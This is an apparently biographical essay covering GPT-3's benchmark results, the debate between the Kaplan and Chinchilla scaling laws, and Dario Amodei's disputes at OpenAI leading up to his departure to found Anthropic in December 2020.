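GPT-3 improved greatly on GPT-2, which had scored about 4% on Natural Questions and 55 on CoQA. On LAMBADA, the examples helped by showing that the answer was always a single word. One example was not enough, and GPT-3 did worse with one (72.5%) than with none (76.2%).

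GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit additions, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones and a tenth of five-digit ones. Memorisation explains little of this. The team searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test and found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked like those of a person working out the sum.

The news test was more demanding for readers than the Cornell surveys of GPT-2, because it asked them directly whether a person or a machine had written each article. About 80 Americans per model judged articles of around 200 words, which a program had selected to prevent cherry-picking. They identified the smallest model's articles correctly 76% of the time, but GPT-3's only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy for GPT-3 was also 52% in a smaller test with 500-word articles.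 Factual errors were one of the remaining clues that a machine had written an article, but the readers could not look anything up.

GPT-3 was weakest when it had to compare two pieces of text. It did no better than guessing on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and only slightly better when judging whether one sentence followed from another. It struggled with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. Its longer texts sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves.

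### Test questions in the training data

When a model is trained on much of the web, its training data may include the tests later used to evaluate it. The team tried to remove test material before training GPT-3, but a bug made the filter miss some of it, particularly in long documents such as books. Retraining would have cost too much, so they flagged every test item that shared a run of words, usually 13, with the training data and scored GPT-3 again on the rest.

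Removing the potentially contaminated items hardly changed most scores, even though they made up more than half of the items in a quarter of the tests. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell by three percentage points. On the Winograd test of ambiguous pronouns, the team found 132 of the 273 items in the training data, although in a different format. They marked both results with an asterisk and dropped several language modelling tests that were almost entirely in the training data. The check is imperfect because the remaining items might be easier, which would hide the effect of memorisation.

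### Who did what

Both papers list each author's contributions, so Amodei's role is clearer than it is for GPT-2. Kaplan and McCandlish led the work on scaling laws, while Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". Tom Brown and Alec Radford helped develop the transformer code, and Radford also worked on the datasets. The scaling laws were therefore not Amodei's discovery, although they fit what he had argued in his memo.

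Amodei's part in GPT-3 was much larger. The paper's contributions statement ends, "Dario Amodei designed and led the research." He also helped build the training system, run the training experiments, set up the tests and write the paper. Brown, the first of four equal lead authors, did much of the same engineering and experimental work. Kaplan and McCandlish supplied the scaling predictions and studied how larger models learn from prompts. Radford had first shown that few-shot learning occurs in language models. Since Amodei helped write the paper, this is partly his own account, but 30 colleagues also put their names to it.

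### Chinchilla and the case for more data

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that GPT-3 and its successors were too large for the amount of data they had. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best size in three different ways. All three methods suggested that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as C^0.5. The difference from the 2020 advice grows quickly with compute:

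| Rule | Model size, 10× compute | Tokens, 10× compute | Model size, 1,000× compute | Tokens, 1,000× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.4× | 1.9× | 155× | 6.5× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 3.2× | 3.2× | 32× | 32× |

DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the data. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, but it used about half as much compute. This pair of DeepMind models is the only direct evidence for the rule at large scale, although the smaller runs also support it.

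The new rule works out at about 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had 1.7. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of its size needed around 4 trillion tokens, more than 12 times what it got. Their formula for loss shows what the shortage cost:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Epoch AI researchers, re-estimated the constants as E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, GPT-3's penalty is about 0.06 for size and 0.13 for data.

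Using GPT-3's training compute for a model with about 50 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens would have lowered the total loss only from 2.01 to 1.99. But the same formula implies that a model with a better balance of parameters and tokens could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the compute, and would have been much cheaper to run. These figures are rough because the constants come from DeepMind's data rather than OpenAI's.

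The correction does little to weaken Amodei's hypothesis, which listed the quantity of data as an ingredient alongside compute, but it is evidence against the narrower claim that big models matter more than big data.

### Why the two rules differed

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for lowering it in all their models, so results taken partway through a run made short training look less effective than it was.

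Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation in how Kaplan's team counted parameters in 2020. A language model has a table, called the embedding, that turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan's team left it out of the count because this gave cleaner curves. The embedding is a tiny part of GPT-3 but makes up nearly a third of the smallest GPT-2 model. As small models grow, its share shrinks, so the count without it rises faster than the true size. A curve fitted to small models therefore overstates how fast model size should grow.

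To check this, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes in the 2020 study, without counting embedding parameters. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five very small models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. Changing the learning rate schedule had much less effect.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result with larger experiments. They too found that the biggest cause of the discrepancy was leaving out part of the compute, but they identified two others. Kaplan's team had not fully tuned its training settings for each model, and its warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, was too long for small models. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens.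 At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters needs only a billion tokens in total, so its training would end before the warm-up did.

### Do the laws still hold?

Researchers still use such formulas but disagree about the details. *Skaling* (2026) combined features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas and compared the new formula with Chinchilla's on several collections of training runs. Both fitted one large collection almost perfectly. When the researchers fitted both to a restricted part of that collection and predicted runs far outside that range, Chinchilla's error was about six times the new formula's. Developers depend on such predictions when they plan a model much larger than any they have trained.

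Many developers also deliberately depart from the Chinchilla ratio, often by training small models on far more data. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it excludes the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for small models.

Loss is a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Brown and colleagues found that lower loss brought gains on a wide range of tasks, but unevenly. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems only about half the time and scored less than 10% on every other kind of arithmetic. GPT-3 could do most three-digit sums, although the loss had fallen smoothly between the two models. On WiC, GPT-3 still did no better than chance.

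OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiments with human feedback showed that a model can become more useful without predicting text better. The GPT-3 team expected prediction alone to reach its limits eventually, partly because it weights every token equally. One of the remedies they suggested was learning the objective from people, which Amodei had been working on since 2017.

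## From research director to vice president, and the decision to leave, 2018–2020

Amodei had been vice president of research for about half a year when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Seven months later he resigned, along with six colleagues who became his co-founders at Anthropic. Most of what outsiders know about his authority and his quarrels at OpenAI comes from journalists' interviews with insiders, many of whom have a stake in one of the two companies. Tech Brew reports that a New Yorker investigation also drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took at the time, which give only his side.

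### Titles and authority

Amodei's first senior role was in safety. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, calls him OpenAI's head of safety. By the time of the early GPT models he was research director, according to the Wall Street Journal account in To Vima. In 2019 he asked Sam Altman, the co-founder then running OpenAI, to make him vice president of research. Altman agreed, and told the board in an email that November that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in" when colleagues wanted to pursue them.

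Biographies that say he was vice president from 2016 therefore date the title about three years too early. The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic's website, as cited in ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026), gives only his last title at OpenAI.

When Amodei left, OpenAI credited him with setting its research direction jointly with Sutskever. In 2018 he began pushing for OpenAI to check papers for "information hazards" before publication, meaning knowledge that could do harm simply by spreading, such as by alerting a rival country to a major advance. OpenAI's staff normally shared their code and discussed their work in channels open to the whole company. Two people told The Information that Amodei's safety team, and later the team that built GPT-3, made many of their channels private. He sometimes wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed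 out printed copies.

Amodei had less say over who ran the company. In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what each employee had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the staff lost their jobs, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. Musk left in early 2018, and Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. According to To Vima, Altman accepted this, but Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him if he did badly. Amodei thought the two promises conflicted.

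### The dispute over the language project

After Radford's early work on GPT, Brockman wanted to join the language project, but Amodei, the research director, wanted to keep him out. So did Daniela Amodei, who was running the project with Radford. She knew Brockman from the payments company Stripe, and he had recruited her to OpenAI, where she worked on engineering management and hiring. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board.

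Brockman appealed to Altman, who pressed both Amodeis to find Brockman a role. Daniela offered to step down rather than work with Brockman, and Altman asked her to stay. At a staff meeting, Dario then listed his reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. This mortified Radford, who felt that the executives were using his preferences in their fight. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

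Amodei could thus keep a co-founder off one of OpenAI's most promising projects against Altman's wishes. In March 2020, Altman asked the executives to review one another, and Brockman used his review to accuse Daniela of inventing bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman had read the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

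### The plan to raise money from governments

The first serious policy dispute was over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. It arose in late 2017, when Musk was withdrawing and OpenAI needed money. An adviser Amodei had hired gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how the laboratory could coordinate AI companies and eventually help create an international system for managing advanced AI. The presentation gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments.

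Accounts of the plan differ. To Vima reports that Brockman had in mind the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, to avoid destabilising the world order. According to 龙's summary of Roose's Atlantic article, Brockman and Sutskever devised an auction of rights to OpenAI's future technology. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from private companies anyway, so OpenAI might as well sell it and use the money. In 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another summary of the article, the idea began as an international consortium to share AGI's benefits and manage its risks, then became a contest in which countries would pay for priority access. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) also names the United States, China and Russia.

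In December 2017 Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to object that the plan would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He saw selling AGI to Russia or China as close to treason and considered resigning. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The disagreement may partly be over what counts as selling AGI, since a government could pay for early use of it without owning it.

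In 2018 Amodei proposed that companies and governments seeking access to AGI should have to respect democratic and human rights norms. Other managers replied that OpenAI was in no position to judge this, and the idea was dropped. His proposal suggests that he was concerned more with which governments got AGI, and on what terms, than with whether governments got it at all.

### The Charter and the Microsoft deal

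OpenAI published a Charter in April 2018, promising that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race in which developers had no time for safety precautions. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The most likely way to keep this promise was for the safer project to acquire OpenAI, and a large investor might want the right to block a sale. Amodei therefore insisted, while OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019, that Microsoft have no veto over a future acquisition. According to 龙, Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei came to believe that Altman had either conceded the point to close the deal or never raised it, and had then lied to him. The Charter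 still contained the promise, but a veto could have stopped OpenAI from keeping it. 龙's summary doesn't include a response from Altman on this point, and Amodei's belief doesn't prove what happened in the negotiations.

Amodei's own side may also have delayed the deal. A former OpenAI executive told The Information that the safety team held up the deal for months in 2019 because its members feared that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained, might count as AGI. Once trained, GPT-3 struggled with four-digit addition. Delays like this frustrated colleagues who wanted to start selling products, and the former executive compared the safety team to a priesthood.

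### GPT-3 as a commercial service

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to selected customers through an API, which let their software send prompts to the model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI said the income would help pay for its research and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. It could cut off a customer who misused GPT-3, which it could not do with GPT-2 because that model was downloadable.

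That safeguard depended partly on whom OpenAI let in. During the private test, Amodei asked Altman for a list of approved customers, and Altman gave him one. Amodei later said that he had found a longer list, which Altman had not mentioned. Altman also met the rapper Kanye West in 2020 and suggested that he join the test, until Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, stopped it. Both stories come from 龙's summary, again without a reply from Altman. They matter mainly as examples of the incidents Amodei was by then recording, in which he believed Altman had misled him or acted recklessly.

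### Why a safety researcher built larger models

Amodei thought that safety research needed powerful models. RLHF had worked on simulated robots and video games, but he wanted people to give feedback on questions of human values. In 2019 he told an interviewer that this required a language model that could hold a meaningful conversation about those values, which GPT-1 could not do. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes him in March 2022 describing his group's work at OpenAI as a bet on "scaling plus safety".

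He also had a strategic reason: a lead over other developers would give OpenAI time to make its models safe. In a 2023 podcast he recalled that GPT-2 had alarmed him, because it seemed able to reason about almost anything and would clearly improve with more data and compute. He had wondered whether he was crazy or seeing something others had missed. Inside OpenAI he argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, and Altman agreed. Some researchers wanted to grow the models more gradually, which they thought was more scientific and predictable. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand graphics processors in the supercomputer that Microsoft was about to provide.

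Critics who share Amodei's concern about AI risk argue that he helped create the race he was trying to win. In April 2019, a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 helped overcome Bill Gates's doubts about Microsoft's investment. Microsoft's money and machines then made GPT-3 possible. Competitors learned from the papers on scaling laws and GPT-3 that making models larger would keep improving them. After GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers to do the same.

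It is uncertain how much time was lost as a result. Nvidia trained a larger model than GPT-2 in 2019, so OpenAI was not alone in scaling up. But Google's leaders did not commit fully until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their delay makes it less likely that another company would soon have built GPT-3 anyway, but it also suggests that GPT-3 alone did not start the race in earnest. Amodei had left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT appeared.

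Amodei's closest reply is about Anthropic rather than OpenAI. In Chang's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, he put the chance of civilisational collapse at 10–25% and argued that Anthropic lowers that risk more than it raises it. He thinks if the more trustworthy developers adopt good standards together, the others will have to follow. This is a weak defence of what happened at OpenAI, because his plan there relied on holding models back, but OpenAI published the method for training GPT-3 in May 2020 and was selling access to it in June.

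### The break with Altman

The agreement of November 2019 did not last. A few months later, Altman called Dario and Daniela into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, but Daniela called in the executive, who did not know what he was talking about. According to To Vima, Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. Altman has since said that he remembers the meeting somewhat differently, and that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

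Altman's suspicion may have had some basis. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a news report that Amodei and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, and left after they failed. The report cites three people familiar with the attempt, but does not establish that it had begun when Altman confronted the Amodeis.

Amodei had been thinking about leaving since at least 2019, when he considered moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws, suggested that he instead start a company with OpenAI's other safety-minded researchers. Late in 2020, Altman visited Amodei at home to ask him to stay. Amodei said that he would have to report directly to the board and that he could not work with Brockman. By one account, he also asked for the safety team to have a veto over new products. He expected Altman to refuse, but hoped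 the demand would force a compromise.

Amodei says he left because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders. He told Chang that he had disagreed with them about safety but that this "alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said that dishonesty and the sense that the leaders' values were not what they claimed made it hard to stay.

The disagreement was partly about commerce. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address AGI's wider dangers and opportunities. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. He had first considered resigning in 2017, long before OpenAI had a language model to sell, so GPT-3's commercial release cannot fully explain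 his departure.

To Vima gives more weight to power and credit. Amodei complained that Altman played down his role, and he resented that Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast when Amodei had contributed more to it. He was also angry in 2018 when he learned that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama and hadn't told him. Credit is probably the weakest explanation for his departure, since Altman had promised him equal publicity in 2019 and the fighting soon resumed.

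Distrust of Altman and a desire for power are harder to separate as motives, because either could have led Amodei to ask for formal authority. If he believed that Altman broke promises, he had little reason to rely on another one. Some colleagues had already tired of how Amodei argued. They recalled that he would call a course of action morally right, on grounds of safety, as a shortcut to winning the debate.

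### The departure, December 2020

The seven future founders planned their exit in a private chat channel called "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". They discussed which researchers to recruit, where to find money and how many graphics processors they would need, according to 量子位. The group called its negotiations with OpenAI "The Divorce", and Daniela led them. The two sides agreed to a few weeks in which the founders could recruit OpenAI staff, followed by a year without poaching. The founders could also take some internal research documents, and both sides promised not to disparage each other in public.

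Amodei announced the resignations at an online staff meeting in December. Clark had just typed "I love you all" in the chat when OpenAI removed all seven from the call, closed their email and chat accounts and locked their laptops remotely. In its public announcement on 29 December, OpenAI praised Amodei's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. To Vima reports that nearly a dozen people left with him within weeks.

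A few hours after the staff meeting, the seven founders held their first video call. They had no computers, graphics processors or data of their own. They had considered the name Sparrow Systems before settling on Anthropic. In 2021, Amodei wrote a vision for the company as a safety laboratory of about 50 people, and he estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion.
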